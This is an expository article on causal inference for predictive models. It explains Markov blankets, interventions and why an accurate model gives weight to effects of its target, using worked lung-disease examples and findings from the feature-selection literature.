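# Why a predictive model's causal structure differs from that of its target: Markov blankets, descendants and the parents of predictions

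## The target, its prediction and one graph that holds both

A predictive model is a function that takes measured variables, its features, and returns an estimate of another quantity, the target. Training adjusts the function to bring its estimates as close as possible to the target's recorded values. This procedure does not use any information about cause and effect. A feature is useful if it carries information about the target, and the target's effects often carry as much information about it as its causes do.

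Smoking causes lung cancer, and coughing is a symptom of it. A model that estimates a patient's chance of having the disease will usually do better with both facts than with smoking alone, so training for accuracy tends to produce a model that uses both. Coughing is then an effect of the disease but a cause of the model's prediction, because the recorded cough is an input that helps to determine the estimate. If a doctor suppresses the cough with syrup, the model's estimate will fall but the tumour will be unaffected. This can happen even when the model's estimates are as accurate as the data allow. Anyone who wants to use the model to understand how the disease works, or to decide what to change, therefore needs to distinguish the causal structure that produces the target (the disease) from the one that produces the prediction.

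### Causal graphs

The simplest fact in this example is that symptoms do not cause diseases. Ordinary probability has no notation for this, as Pearl (2009) observes in *Causal inference in statistics*. We can write P(disease | symptom), the probability of the disease given the symptom, but that only records an association between the two, and association has no direction.

The geneticist Sewall Wright proposed a remedy in the 1920s, which was to pair equations with a diagram. Let Y be the severity of a disease and S the severity of a symptom:

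Y = U_Y
S = βY + U_S

The U terms stand for everything else that influences each variable, and β is the strength of the disease's effect on the symptom. One could rearrange the second line into Y = (S − U_S)/β and misread it as a claim that the symptom influences the disease, so Wright added an arrow, Y → S, to show the direction. A structural equation is one read as a mechanism in which the right side determines the left. It need not be linear; the general form is S = f(Y, U_S), where f can be any function. Pearl stresses that the missing arrows represent the assumptions. An arrow allows for an influence of some strength, possibly zero, whereas omitting the arrow from S to Y means assuming that S has no direct influence on Y.

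A causal graph is a diagram of variables with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and no cycles. A variable's parents are its direct causes, its children are its direct effects, and its descendants are all the variables that can be reached from it by following arrows forward. Its spouses are the other parents of its children. A root is a variable without parents.

*LUCAS and LUCAP*, which describes two artificial data sets, contains a lung-cancer graph with full probability tables, which make it convenient for practice. The numbers are made up, which is why about 74% of this population has lung cancer. Anxiety and peer pressure lead to smoking, which causes yellow fingers and cancer. A genetic factor causes cancer and attention disorder. Cancer causes coughing and fatigue. Allergy also causes coughing, and coughing adds to fatigue. Fatigue and attention disorder lead to car accidents.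 Being born on an even day is connected to nothing. So the parents of cancer are smoking and genetics, its children are coughing and fatigue, its descendants also include car accidents, and allergy is its spouse. Coughing is both a child and a spouse of cancer, because it is also a parent of fatigue.

### Chains, forks and colliders

How the arrows meet determines which variables carry information about which others. Anxiety → smoking → cancer is a chain. Anxious people in this population smoke more and so have more cancer, but once we know whether a person smokes, their anxiety gives no further information about whether they have cancer. Yellow fingers ← smoking → cancer is a fork, and finger colour also gives no further information about cancer once we know whether the person smokes. The tables imply that 83% of people with yellow fingers have cancer, against 42% of people without. Among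 smokers, the figure is 86% whatever the colour of their fingers.

In cancer → coughing ← allergy, coughing is a collider, and the pattern reverses. Cancer and allergy are independent in the whole population, so the chance of cancer is 74% whether or not someone has an allergy. But among people who cough, 94% of those without an allergy have cancer, compared with 81% of those with one. An allergy is an alternative explanation for the cough, so it weakens the cough as evidence of cancer. This is often called "explaining away" or Berkson's paradox. Pearl illustrates it with two independent coins and a witness who reports that at least one came up tails. Given that report, heads on the first coin guarantees tails on the second, although neither coin influences the other.

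Learning about something further downstream of the collider can have the same effect. *Conditional Independence and Its Representations* (Pearl, Geiger and Verma, 1989) explains this and gives the general rule, d-separation, which covers graphs of any size. A set of known variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in the set, or a collider that is not in the set and has no descendants in it. If the set blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given the set in every distribution the graph can generate.

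The converse needs an extra assumption, because two variables with an open path between them could still be independent by coincidence, for example if a positive and a negative influence cancel exactly. Yu, Liu and Li (2018), in *A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection*, rule this out by making the usual assumption of faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data follows from the graph.

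### The Markov blanket

We can use d-separation to find which variables, once known, make the target independent of all the rest. Pearl (1988), in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, introduced the term Markov blanket for such a set. According to a corollary in the paper by Pearl and colleagues, the target's parents, children and spouses (its children's other parents) together always form a Markov blanket. The set includes the spouses because a child is a collider between the target and the child's other parents, so once the child is known, those parents become informative about the target.

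For lung cancer in the toy graph, the blanket is smoking, genetics, coughing, fatigue and allergy. Only the first two are causes of cancer. Allergy by itself carries no information about cancer and becomes useful only to someone who also knows about the cough or something downstream of it, such as fatigue. Given the true probabilities, these five features allow the best possible prediction of cancer, and adding the other six would not improve it.

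Marx and Vreeken (2018), in *Causal Discovery by Telling Apart Parents and Children*, define the Markov blanket as the smallest set of variables that makes the target independent of all the others, given that set. Other papers call any such set a blanket and use "Markov boundary" for a blanket with no smaller blanket inside it. *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity*, a study of predictive gene "signatures", follows this second convention. Under faithfulness, the smallest set consists of the target's parents, children and spouses, so Marx and Vreeken's blanket is the same as the Markov boundary.

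### Observing a value and setting it

Everything so far concerns what one can infer from seeing a value. Setting a value is a different operation, which Pearl writes as do(X = x). It replaces the structural equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the graph, this removes the arrows into X and keeps the arrows out of it, so setting X can affect variables downstream of it but not those upstream.

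In the toy population, 89% of people who cough have cancer, so P(cancer | coughing) is 0.89. If someone made the whole population cough by releasing an irritant, the share with cancer would stay at 74%, so P(cancer | do(coughing)) is 0.74. The intervention cuts the arrow from cancer to coughing, so a cough is no longer evidence of cancer. Similarly, 83% of people with yellow fingers have cancer, but painting everyone's fingers yellow would leave the share at 74%. For smoking, the two figures are the same. 86% of smokers have cancer, and 86% of the population would have it if everyone were made to smoke. The figures match because anxiety and peer pressure, the only things in this graph that influence both smoking and cancer, affect cancer only through smoking. If the genetic factor also led people to smoke, the two figures would generally differ.

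Wright's two equations show the same asymmetry in symbols. If both variables are scaled to mean zero and variance one, and U_Y and U_S are independent, the best linear prediction of the symptom from the disease is βY, and the best linear prediction of the disease from the symptom is βS, with the same β. But setting the disease to y gives an average symptom of βy, while setting the symptom to s leaves the average disease at zero.

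Interventions also change which features are informative. *LUCAS and LUCAP* describes a version of the data in which an outside agent sets smoking, yellow fingers, fatigue and attention disorder in the test population. Fatigue then drops out of cancer's Markov blanket, because cancer no longer affects it. In another version, the agent sets every variable except cancer, and only the two direct causes, smoking and genetics, still predict cancer.

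### The prediction as a node of its own

None of these graphs contains the model. Blöbaum and Shimizu (2017), in *Estimation of Interventional Effects of Features on Prediction*, put it there. They keep the graph of the world as it is, with Y in its place, and add one new node, Ŷ, for the model's output. The parents of Ŷ are exactly the model's inputs. For a linear model, the strength of each new arrow is the coefficient that training gave to that input. (They did this in order to calculate which change to a feature would bring about a wanted prediction.)

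The prediction belongs in the graph because a trained model that reads a patient's record and returns a number is a causal mechanism, with the structural equation Ŷ = f(inputs). This is the only equation in the graph that we can look up. In Wright's example of a disease and its symptom, the combined graph is Y → S → Ŷ. This is the simplest form of the puzzle from the beginning, since S is a child of the target and a parent of the prediction. There is no arrow from Y to Ŷ because the model never receives the target as an input. The two are correlated because the target's effects, and possibly its causes, feed into the prediction.

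Blöbaum and Shimizu write that "any descendant of Y would be a parent of Ŷ". That holds in their standard setting, where the model takes every variable except the target as input. If a model has fewer inputs, it holds only for the descendants the model takes as input. For example, coughing and fatigue are parents of the prediction in a cancer model restricted to the Markov blanket, but car accidents are not.

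With both nodes in one graph, three questions come apart that are easy to run together when "the outcome" means sometimes Y and sometimes Ŷ:

- What does the model compute? That is, how does its output change if one input changes and the other inputs stay fixed?
- What would happen to Ŷ if someone changed the world and the model then read the new values?
- What would happen to Y?

Suppose a model takes smoking and coughing as its only inputs and has learned the correct probabilities from the toy population. It returns 95% for a smoker who coughs, 59% for a smoker who doesn't, 58% for a non-smoker who coughs and 10% for a non-smoker who doesn't. The table is calculated from these four numbers and the published probabilities.

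| Change | People with cancer (Y) | Average prediction (Ŷ) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 74% |
| Edit every record to "non-smoker", leave the world alone | 74% | 44% |
| do(smoking = no) | 33% | 33% |
| do(coughing = no) | 74% | 47% |
| do(coughing = yes) | 74% | 86% |
| do(genetic factor = present) | 96% | 79% |

The second and third rows both change smokers to non-smokers in the model's input, but they give different predictions. Editing the records leaves the recorded coughs unchanged. If nobody had smoked, fewer people would have had cancer and fewer coughs would have been recorded. We therefore need only the model's function to work out the effect of editing the records, but we also need the graph of the world to work out what the model would have predicted if nobody had smoked.

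In the coughing rows, Ŷ changes a lot while Y does not change. The genetic factor causes cancer but is not an input to the model. Giving it to everyone raises the cancer rate to 96%, but the prediction rises by less, and only because more people cough. If smoking were the model's only input, the prediction would not have changed.

When the model's inputs are anything other than the parents of Y, the average of Ŷ under an intervention can differ from the average of Y, and one cannot tell from the model's accuracy whether it will. Blöbaum and Shimizu state that the two averages always differ in this case, which is slightly too strong. They coincide in the do(smoking = no) row, although one input is an effect of cancer and one of the parents is missing.

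How much the causes of the target Y and its prediction Ŷ can differ depends on where Y sits in the graph. Only an intervention on an ancestor of Y, a variable from which arrows lead to Y, can change Y, whereas an intervention on any input to the model, or on an ancestor of an input, can change Ŷ. Blöbaum and Shimizu point out the extreme case, in which the target is a root, meaning it has no ancestors. A feature may then be an effect of the target or of something unrelated to it, but it cannot be a cause of the target, so intervening on the features can change only the prediction.

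## Four variables: why an accurate model gives weight to effects of the target

The lung-cancer graph has eleven features, and calculating predictions from its probability tables is tedious without a computer. A system with four variables and two linear equations has the same mismatch between the causes of the target and the causes of the prediction, and one can derive every number in it by hand:

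Y = C + U_Y
S = Y + T + U_S

In this example, the target Y is the severity of a lung disease. C, a cause of Y, is the patient's past exposure to smoke. S, a symptom of Y, is the severity of the cough, and T, another cause of the cough, is the severity of an allergy. C, T and the two noise terms are independent, and each has mean 0 and variance 1, so zero represents the average patient. The graph is C → Y → S ← T. C is a parent of Y, S is a child and T is a spouse, and these three features form Y's Markov blanket.

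### The best prediction

Suppose we train a model to predict Y from C, S and T by minimising its average squared error. C provides a forecast of Y. If we knew only C, our best prediction of Y would be C, with error U_Y, which has variance 1. The symptom S provides a measurement of Y. Subtracting T from both sides of the second equation gives S − T = Y + U_S, so the cough minus the allergy's contribution equals the severity of the disease plus noise, which also has variance 1.

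The model can average the two, with weight w on the measurement:

Ŷ = (1 − w)C + w(S − T)

The error, Ŷ − Y, is then wU_S − (1 − w)U_Y. Because the noise terms are independent, its variance is w² + (1 − w)², which is smallest at w = 0.5. So the best prediction is

Ŷ = 0.5C + 0.5S − 0.5T

and its error variance is 0.5. No other linear formula does better, because the remaining error is uncorrelated with C, S and T, which means that none of them could help to reduce it further. If the noise is normally distributed, no non-linear formula does better either.

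The same method gives the best linear prediction from any subset of the features:

| Features available | Best prediction | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| None, or T alone | 0 | 2 |
| C | C | 1 |
| S | 0.5S | 1 |
| C and S | 0.67C + 0.33S | 0.67 |
| S and T | 0.67S − 0.67T | 0.67 |
| C, S and T | 0.5C + 0.5S − 0.5T | 0.5 |

The symptom alone predicts the target exactly as well as the cause alone. The allergy has no predictive value by itself, but adding it to the cause and the symptom cuts the error variance from 0.67 to 0.5. A model that uses only the cause has twice the error variance of a model that uses all three features, so training for accuracy leads to the latter.

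A target with no measured causes is an extreme case. Piccininni, Konigorski and colleagues (2020), in *Directed Acyclic Graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling*, simulated 100,000 data sets from random graphs with 25 variables each. In 37,281 of them the outcome had no parents, so a model restricted to direct causes would have had no predictors. In 92% of the rest, the parents-only model was no better calibrated than the Markov-blanket model. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. A well-calibrated model can still be poor at distinguishing high-risk patients from low-risk ones, so this result is only indirect evidence about accuracy.

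*Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (Pfister, Williams and colleagues, 2019) derives the exact least-squares weights for any linear system without cycles and with independent noise. The weights equal the true causal coefficients plus a correction, which is zero if the target has no children. In our system the causal coefficients of C, S and T are 1, 0 and 0, and the formula gives corrections of −0.5, +0.5 and −0.5.

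The size of the correction depends on the noise. In general, the best weight on the measurement S − T is

w = Var(U_Y) / (Var(U_Y) + Var(U_S))

If the cough tracked the disease very closely, with Var(U_S) = 0.01, the weight on the cough would be about 0.99 and the weight on smoke exposure about 0.01. Exposure would cause the disease as strongly as before, so a small weight on a feature is no evidence that the feature is a weak cause.

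### What each weight means

For each feature, there are three different answers to the question of what happens when it goes up by one unit:

| Feature | Input change: effect on Ŷ | do(): effect on average Ŷ | do(): effect on average Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (cause) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| S (symptom) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| T (other cause of the symptom) | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Smoke exposure has a real effect of 1 on the disease but a weight of only 0.5 in the model. If a patient's exposure increases by one unit, the disease and the cough each get worse by one unit. Two of the model's inputs then rise, each adding 0.5, so the prediction correctly rises by 1. If someone instead edits only the recorded exposure, the record describes a patient with more exposure but the same cough. This is evidence that the other influences on the disease, U_Y, are lower, so the prediction rises by only 0.5.

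The symptom has the same weight as the cause, although it causes nothing in this graph. It is useful because it carries information about U_Y, the part of the disease that smoke exposure does not explain. A syrup that reduces everyone's cough by one unit lowers the average prediction by 0.5 but does not change the disease.

The weight on T is the easiest to misread. The allergy is independent of the disease, but its weight is negative, as if the allergy protected people's lungs. T has this weight because S is a collider. For two patients with average smoke exposure (C = 0) and the same bad cough (S = 2), the model predicts a severity of 1 if the patient's allergy is average (T = 0), and 0 if T = 2, because the allergy then accounts for the whole cough. But if everybody's allergy actually got worse by one unit, everybody's cough would too. The contributions of T (−0.5) and S (+0.5) to the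 prediction would cancel, so Ŷ would not change on average, and neither would Y.

Removing the symptom from the inputs makes the model's weights equal the causal effects. T then becomes useless, the best prediction is Ŷ = C, and all three numbers for C are 1. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Linking a predictive model to causal effect estimation*, prove a version of this for predictive models of any form. If the inputs include every direct cause of the target and nothing that the target affects, then changing one cause in the input shows how the target would respond if someone changed that cause and held the others fixed. In our system, removing the symptom also doubles the error variance.

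### Which interventions leave the prediction right

In the table above, the average prediction changes exactly as the target does for C and T, and differs only for S. This follows from a general rule about children of the target.

If a graph has no hidden common causes, the joint probability of all its variables is a product with one factor for each variable, namely the probability of that variable given its parents. For our system the product is

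P(C) × P(T) × P(Y | C) × P(S | Y, T)

To find the probability of Y given everything else, hold the other variables at their observed values and see how the product changes with Y. Any factor that does not contain Y is a constant, and it cancels when we rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Y appears in its own factor and in the factor of each of its children, so

P(Y | all other variables) ∝ P(Y | parents of Y) × ∏ P(child | parents of that child)

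where ∝ means "is proportional to" and the product ∏ runs over the children of Y. The right side contains only Y, its parents, its children and its spouses, so it is also P(Y | blanket). With normally distributed noise, the two factors in our example are bell curves in Y, one centred on C and the other on S − T, both with variance 1. Their product is a bell curve centred halfway between them with variance 0.5, which is the prediction and error variance that we found before.

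An intervention on a variable replaces that variable's factor and leaves the others unchanged. Setting C or T replaces P(C) or P(T), neither of which is in the formula for P(Y | blanket), so the model's formula is as correct after the intervention as before. Setting S replaces P(S | Y, T), which is in the formula, with a distribution that does not depend on Y. The correct prediction is then C, but the trained model still puts half its weight on S − T. In general, P(Y | blanket) stays correct after any intervention that does not act on Y or a child of Y.

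The result about averages takes one more step. The model returns the average of Y among patients with a given combination of inputs. If that average stays the same for every combination, then averaging over all the patients after the intervention must give the average of Y:

E[Ŷ | do(X = x)] = E[Y | do(X = x)], for every X other than Y and its children

This also covers several interventions at once, and interventions that shift or spread out a variable's values without fixing them. It extends to variables further downstream, such as sick days caused by coughing. Someone can change the number of sick days without affecting the disease or a prediction made from C, S and T.

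The rule explains one of the errors in the lung-cancer example, where the model's only inputs were smoking and coughing. Giving everyone the genetic factor raised the cancer rate to 96% but the average prediction to only 79%. Genetics is a parent of cancer, so a model with the true probabilities and the whole blanket as input would also have averaged 96%. Its predictions would still be wrong under do(coughing), because coughing is a child of cancer.

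Intervening on a child can increase a model's error by more than including the child had reduced it. Suppose an intervention replaced every patient's cough with a random one, unrelated to the disease but with the same mean and variance. The model's error variance would rise from 0.5 to 2.5. Predicting zero for every patient would give 2, and the model that uses only C would stay at 1.

Tillman and Spirtes (2010), in *When causality matters for prediction*, tried to explain why ordinary predictive methods had sometimes outperformed methods based on causal discovery, even though only the causal methods could account for changes in how the target depends on the features. They derived conditions under which manipulating particular variables should not affect predictions of the target, and confirmed them in experiments. They also examined a second possible explanation, that causal-discovery methods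 are especially prone to errors from overfitting, biased samples and wrong assumptions about the form of the relationships. Blöbaum and Shimizu summarise the invariance result as covering changes to any variable that is not a child of Y.

*A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) uses d-separation to prove a narrower version, for interventions on causes of the target. It adds a "switch" to the graph for each variable that someone might manipulate, with an arrow from the switch to the variable. If the model's inputs block every path between the switch and Y, flipping the switch cannot change how Y depends on the inputs. In our system, C blocks the path switch → C → Y. For a switch on the symptom, the path is switch → S ← Y, and using S as an input opens it.

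### When someone will intervene on a child

A developer who expects people to manipulate a symptom can still use some effects of the target. Pfister and colleagues define the stable blanket for this purpose. To find it, the developer first discards each child of Y that interventions will act on, along with all of that child's descendants. The stable blanket then consists of Y's parents, Y's remaining children, and those children's other parents.

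In the four-variable system this leaves only C. But suppose the disease also produces a shadow on an X-ray, R = Y + U_R, where U_R is independent noise with variance 1, and nobody can alter the shadow. The best prediction from all the features is then the average of C, S − T and R, with an error variance of 0.33. Without the cough and the allergy, the best prediction is the average of C and R, which cough syrup does not affect. Its error variance is 0.5, half that of C alone.

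Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, prove that this ordering is general. Under every intervention they allow, the best predictor based on the stable blanket has an expected error no higher than any predictor that ignores the discarded variables, including the best one based on the parents.

A model that uses discarded variables can sometimes do better still, as their counterexample shows. Y is a fair coin. X₂ is a child of Y that people can manipulate. X₁ is a copy of Y, exact when X₂ = 0 and wrong with some probability p below one half when X₂ = 1. The definition discards X₂ because it is a manipulated child, and X₁ because it is a descendant of X₂. Without them, the best a model can do is predict 50% every time, for an average squared error of 0.25. But X₁ is informative about Y whatever anyone does to X₂. A predictor that uses both has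 an average squared error of at most p(1 − p), which is always below 0.25. So the stable blanket is a safe choice of inputs, but discarding a manipulated child's descendants can be overly cautious.

### Conditions on the rule

The rule holds only if the inputs include the whole blanket. Without T, the best prediction is 0.67C + 0.33S, and giving everybody one more unit of allergy raises the prediction by 0.33 even though the disease has not changed. Li and colleagues use wine as an example of the same problem. Price is an effect of quality, but it also depends on the market where the wine is sold. If the data do not record the market, a model that infers quality from price will predict quality incorrectly in a market with different prices.

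Pfister and colleagues analyse a system nearly identical to ours, except that T is an unmeasured disturbance of the symptom that varies between data sets. If V is the variance of the disturbance, the least-squares weights are (1 + V)/(2 + V) on the cause and 1/(2 + V) on the symptom. V = 1 gives the 0.67 and 0.33 above. As V grows, the weight on the symptom shrinks towards zero but reaches it only in the limit, so training data with large disturbances make an ordinary regression rely more on the cause.

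The model must also return the exact average of Y for each combination of inputs. Real models only approximate this average, and an intervention can move people to input values where the approximation is poor. Kühne and colleagues simulated this with a second neural network that chose interventions to increase a model's error. With a non-linear system and limited training data, even the parents-only model did somewhat worse as the permitted interventions grew stronger. This was due purely to imperfect fitting, and the effect shrank as they added training data.

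Finally, the intervention has to keep the inputs within the range of the training data. Almost no patient in our system has an exposure of C = 10. If someone set C to 10, the linear formula would still be right, but only because the system is linear. A random forest, which predicts by averaging the target values of similar training cases, would return roughly what it returns for the most exposed patients it was trained on. Unusual combinations of ordinary values can also make its predictions inaccurate.

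### Hidden common causes

The derivation also assumed that no hidden variable affects two of the others. Let H be a hidden variable with mean 0 and variance 1 that enters the equations of two variables at a time, with all the noise terms still at variance 1. The model is again the best possible one given C, S and T. The last two columns show how much a one-unit intervention changes the averages of Ŷ and Y.

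| H affects | Best prediction | do(C): Ŷ / Y | do(T): Ŷ / Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5C + 0.5S − 0.5T | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| C and Y | 0.6C + 0.6S − 0.6T | **1.2 / 1** | 0 / 0 |
| T and Y | 0.4C + 0.6S − 0.4T | 1 / 1 | **0.2 / 0** |
| C and S | 0.4C + 0.4S − 0.4T | **0.8 / 1** | 0 / 0 |

When H affects both C and Y, the equations are C = H + U_C and Y = C + H + U_Y. H might be poverty, which could expose people to more smoke and also harm their lungs in other ways. Among patients with a given exposure C, the average of H is C/2, so the forecast of Y from exposure is 1.5C, with an error variance of 1.5. The measurement S − T still has an error variance of 1, so it gets a weight of 0.6 and the forecast gets 0.4. The prediction is therefore 0.4 × 1.5C + 0.6(S − T), the formula in the table. If someone raises everybody's exposure by one unit, poverty stays the same, so the disease and the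 cough each increase by 1, but the prediction increases by 1.2.

The factorisation shows what has gone wrong. It still holds for the full graph, but the model does not have H as an input, so we must sum over the values that H might take:

P(Y | C, S, T) ∝ Σ_H P(H) × P(C | H) × P(Y | C, H) × P(S | Y, T)

The factor P(C | H) does not contain Y, but it contains H, so we can no longer take it out of the sum and cancel it. An intervention on C replaces this factor and so changes how Y depends on the inputs.

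The case where H affects C and S is more surprising, because H influences the disease only through exposure, and the intervention acts on neither the disease nor the cough. H could be work in a dusty, smoky workshop, which irritates the throat. In the training data, people with more exposure cough more for a reason unrelated to the disease, and the weights compensate for this. An intervention that raises exposure doesn't produce this extra coughing, but the weights still compensate for it, so the prediction rises by too little.

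König and colleagues give an example from car insurance in which the manipulated feature is neither a cause nor an effect of the target. Defensive drivers tend to buy minivans and also have fewer accidents, but the insurer has no data on how defensively people drive. Buying a minivan would therefore lower a customer's predicted risk without changing their actual risk.

Xiang (2026), in *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles*, works out which sets of inputs remain reliable in such graphs. Xiang's main results require interventions to avoid every variable that a chain of hidden common causes connects to Y, as well as Y itself. If an intervention acts on a variable that such a chain connects to a child of Y, the model must leave out a suitable collider on the connecting path, along with the collider's descendants.

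For the workshop example, this means leaving out the cough. The best prediction is then C, which responds correctly to do(C). Using C alone also works when H affects T and Y. But when H affects C and Y, no selection from the three features is safe under an intervention on C. Including C opens the hidden path between C and Y, while omitting C leaves out its direct effect. A model that uses only C gives it a coefficient of 1.5, which is further from the true effect of 1 than C's coefficient in the model with all three features.

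Hidden common causes also enlarge the blanket, since a feature that shares one with Y is informative about Y even if it is not a parent, child or spouse. Kühne and colleagues appear to have encountered this in a physical experiment. They used a light tunnel, a laboratory device with an adjustable lamp and pairs of infrared and visible-light sensors at three positions. The target was a yes-or-no variable calculated from the first infrared sensor. The published partial graph of the device suggests that the lamp settings account for everything the sensors have in common. But in most training conditions, sensors were still correlated in statistical tests that controlled for the lamp settings. The researchers suspect a hidden common cause such as background light.

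They then let an opponent manipulate the third pair of sensors to lower the model's average prediction. Someone who trusted the published graph would have used only the lamp settings. Adding the second pair of sensors, which the opponent could not manipulate, lowered the error for all but the weakest interventions. The opponent strongly influenced the average prediction only when the model used every sensor, and that model had the largest error under strong interventions.

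## 3,450 synthetic tables: when the Markov blanket is enough

In the four-variable system, every feature belonged to the target's Markov blanket. Most tables also have columns outside the blanket, and some of these record effects of the target. An ideal model that receives every variable except the target gives no weight to a descendant outside the blanket, because the blanket already contains all the information the descendant could add. This contradicts Blöbaum and Shimizu's statement that any descendant of the target becomes a parent of the prediction in such a model. Real models often give these descendants some weight, because the conditions behind the ideal model's result fail or the training data are limited.

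### Why the blanket is sufficient

A set of features is sufficient if the other features have nothing to add about the target once we know the set. The blanket is such a set, because every factor without Y cancels from the factorised joint probability, as in the four-variable system:

P(Y | all features) = P(Y | blanket)

This argument requires a graph without hidden common causes, but not faithfulness. It also applies to any set of features that contains the blanket, including the full set. With unlimited data, a model given every column would predict no worse than one given only the blanket.

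### Why a smaller set usually is not

Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, prove that under certain assumptions every sufficient set contains the whole blanket. They measure a prediction by its squared error. Let g(B) be the best prediction from the blanket and g(S) the best prediction from some other set of features S. Then

error of g(S) = error of g(B) + average of (g(B) − g(S))²

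The cross term is zero because the error of g(B) is uncorrelated with every function of the features. So S predicts as well as the blanket only if the two predictions agree in practically every case.

Now suppose that S omits one member of the blanket, X, and that X can still take any of its values whatever the values in S are. If the two predictions agree, we can calculate g(B) from S alone, so changing X never changes g(B). Therefore, if changing X does sometimes change g(B), S cannot be sufficient.

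The proof assumes positivity, which means that every combination of feature values is possible. It also assumes that each member of the blanket affects the average of Y for at least some values of the other members. Faithfulness almost guarantees this second assumption, since it implies that each member is informative about Y even when we know all the others.

A small change to the four-variable system violates faithfulness. Suppose smoke exposure irritates the throat directly as well as causing the disease, so that S = Y + T + C + U_S. The measurement of the disease is now S − T − C, and averaging it with the forecast C gives

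Ŷ = 0.5C + 0.5(S − T − C) = 0.5S − 0.5T

The ideal model now gives exposure no weight, although exposure still causes the disease with a strength of 1. The error variance is still 0.5. High exposure predicts a worse disease, but it also explains away part of the cough, and at these strengths the two effects cancel exactly. The parents, children and spouses are still a sufficient set, but no longer the smallest one. With almost any other strength for the direct effect, exposure would keep some weight.

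Even under faithfulness, a member of the blanket may be informative only about how much Y varies. Suppose a gene makes disease severity more variable without changing its average. A model given only the gene and smoke exposure doesn't need the gene, because the best prediction is C either way. If the model is also given the cough and the allergy, the gene becomes useful because the best weight on the cough depends on the variance of U_Y.

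Nilsson, Peña and colleagues (2007) show in *Consistent Feature Selection for Pattern Recognition in Polynomial Time* that, even without faithfulness, there is exactly one smallest sufficient set if the data satisfy positivity. It consists of the features that provide information about the target that all the other features together do not. In the example with the cancellation, this set is {S, T}. The researchers argue that positivity is a reasonable assumption for most physical measurements, because measurement noise makes nearly every combination of values possible. Faithfulness is harder to justify, since it can fail when the data omit some of the variables.

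### Duplicated information

Positivity fails if two columns contain the same information. Suppose a clinic scores each patient's cough on two scales, and each score determines the other. A model then needs only one of the scores, so there are two smallest sufficient sets. Borboudakis and Tsamardinos (2021) point out in *Extending greedy feature selection algorithms to multiple solutions* that a common rule, discarding every feature that adds nothing to the others, would remove both scores and lose the cough altogether. They therefore distinguish indispensable features, which belong to every smallest set, from replaceable ones, which belong to some but not all, and redundant ones, which are informative but belong to none.

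Duplication also leaves the causes of the prediction undetermined. If the two scales use the same units, the weight pairs (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.3) all give identical predictions on ordinary data. But if someone alters only the second record, the prediction changes in proportion to the weight training gave that record. More data would not settle this, because all these models are equally accurate.

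The two columns do not have to be copies. *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity* gives an example with three genes, A, B and C, in which both {A, C} and {B, C} are smallest sufficient sets for predicting a disease. A causes the disease and B does not. This can happen if gene A can be off, low or high, but low and high have the same effect on the disease. If B is off exactly when A is off, and is otherwise low or high at random, then A and B carry the same information about the disease, although we cannot calculate one from the other. A researcher who finds only {B, C} will have an optimal predictor but will miss A, which causes the disease.

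The same study's search algorithm, TIE*, found all 72 smallest sufficient sets in simulated data. TIE* finds one set, removes some of its members from the data and searches again, keeping any new set that predicts equally well. In more realistic simulations of gene activity, the number of maximally predictive sets it found fell as the sample grew, then stayed between 160 and 644 for samples of 4,500 or more. *Algorithms for Discovery of Multiple Markov Boundaries* (Statnikov, Lytkin and colleagues, 2013) reports that data with several such sets are common in practice.

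### The loss function and the type of model

The Markov blanket is enough to determine the target's whole probability distribution, but some tasks need less than that. In an example from Nilsson and colleagues, a feature x lies between 0 and 1, and the probability of a positive case is x/2. Since this probability never exceeds one half, a model that must answer yes or no with as few mistakes as possible should always answer no. It does not need x, even though x is the entire blanket, whereas a model that must estimate the probability does.

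Some models, however, need more than the blanket. Suppose an infection can make body temperature either abnormally high or abnormally low. A linear model can extract little information from the temperature, because the average temperature may be about the same in infected and healthy patients. If a nurse writes "abnormal temperature" in the notes, the note is an effect of the temperature and adds no information for a flexible model that already uses the temperature. But the linear model will give the note a large weight, because it cannot extract the same information from the temperature itself.

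For such reasons, Tsamardinos and Aliferis (2003) argue in *Towards Principled Feature Selection* that any practical feature selection method must consider both the learning algorithm and the performance measure. Aliferis, Statnikov and colleagues (2010) write in *Local Causal and Markov Blanket Induction for Causal Discovery and Feature Selection* that the blanket is the best choice if the algorithm can learn P(Y | blanket) and the loss function requires a perfect estimate of that distribution from as few variables as possible.

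### When a descendant outside the blanket gets weight

Let D be the number of sick days that a patient takes because of the cough, with D = S + U_D, where U_D is independent noise with variance 1. D is a descendant of the disease but is not in its blanket, as S separates the two. The ideal model's use of D depends on how well the data record S:

| What the model receives | Best prediction | Error variance |
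|---|---|---|
| C, S, T and D | 0.5C + 0.5S − 0.5T | 0.5 |
| C, T and D, without the cough | 0.67C + 0.33D − 0.33T | 0.67 |
| C, T, D and a noisy record of the cough, S′ | 0.6C + 0.2S′ + 0.2D − 0.4T | 0.6 |

In the first row, D has no weight. It is an input to the model, but it is not a cause of the output.

In the second row, the cough is missing. D − T then equals Y + U_S + U_D, which measures the disease with a noise variance of 2 instead of 1 and gets a weight of one third. Among the measured variables, D now acts as a child of Y, and T as a spouse. Which variables belong to the Markov blanket therefore depends on which features have been measured.

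In the third row, the data include the cough, but with a measurement error of variance 1. The noisy record and the sick days are equally good indicators of the true cough, so the model averages them. Noisy records are common, so we should expect a real model to use some of the target's more distant effects.

Limited training data have a similar result. Even if the data contain an exact record of the cough, an ordinary regression will give D a small weight by chance. This weight is typically about 0.07 with 100 training patients and about 0.007 with 10,000. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, also gives D some weight systematically, because dividing the weight between two correlated columns reduces the penalty. The LASSO's penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, but the variables it keeps do not necessarily belong to the blanket. Piccininni and colleagues fitted the LASSO ten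 times to each of their 100,000 simulated data sets, and at least one fit selected exactly the blanket in only 15.5% of the data sets.

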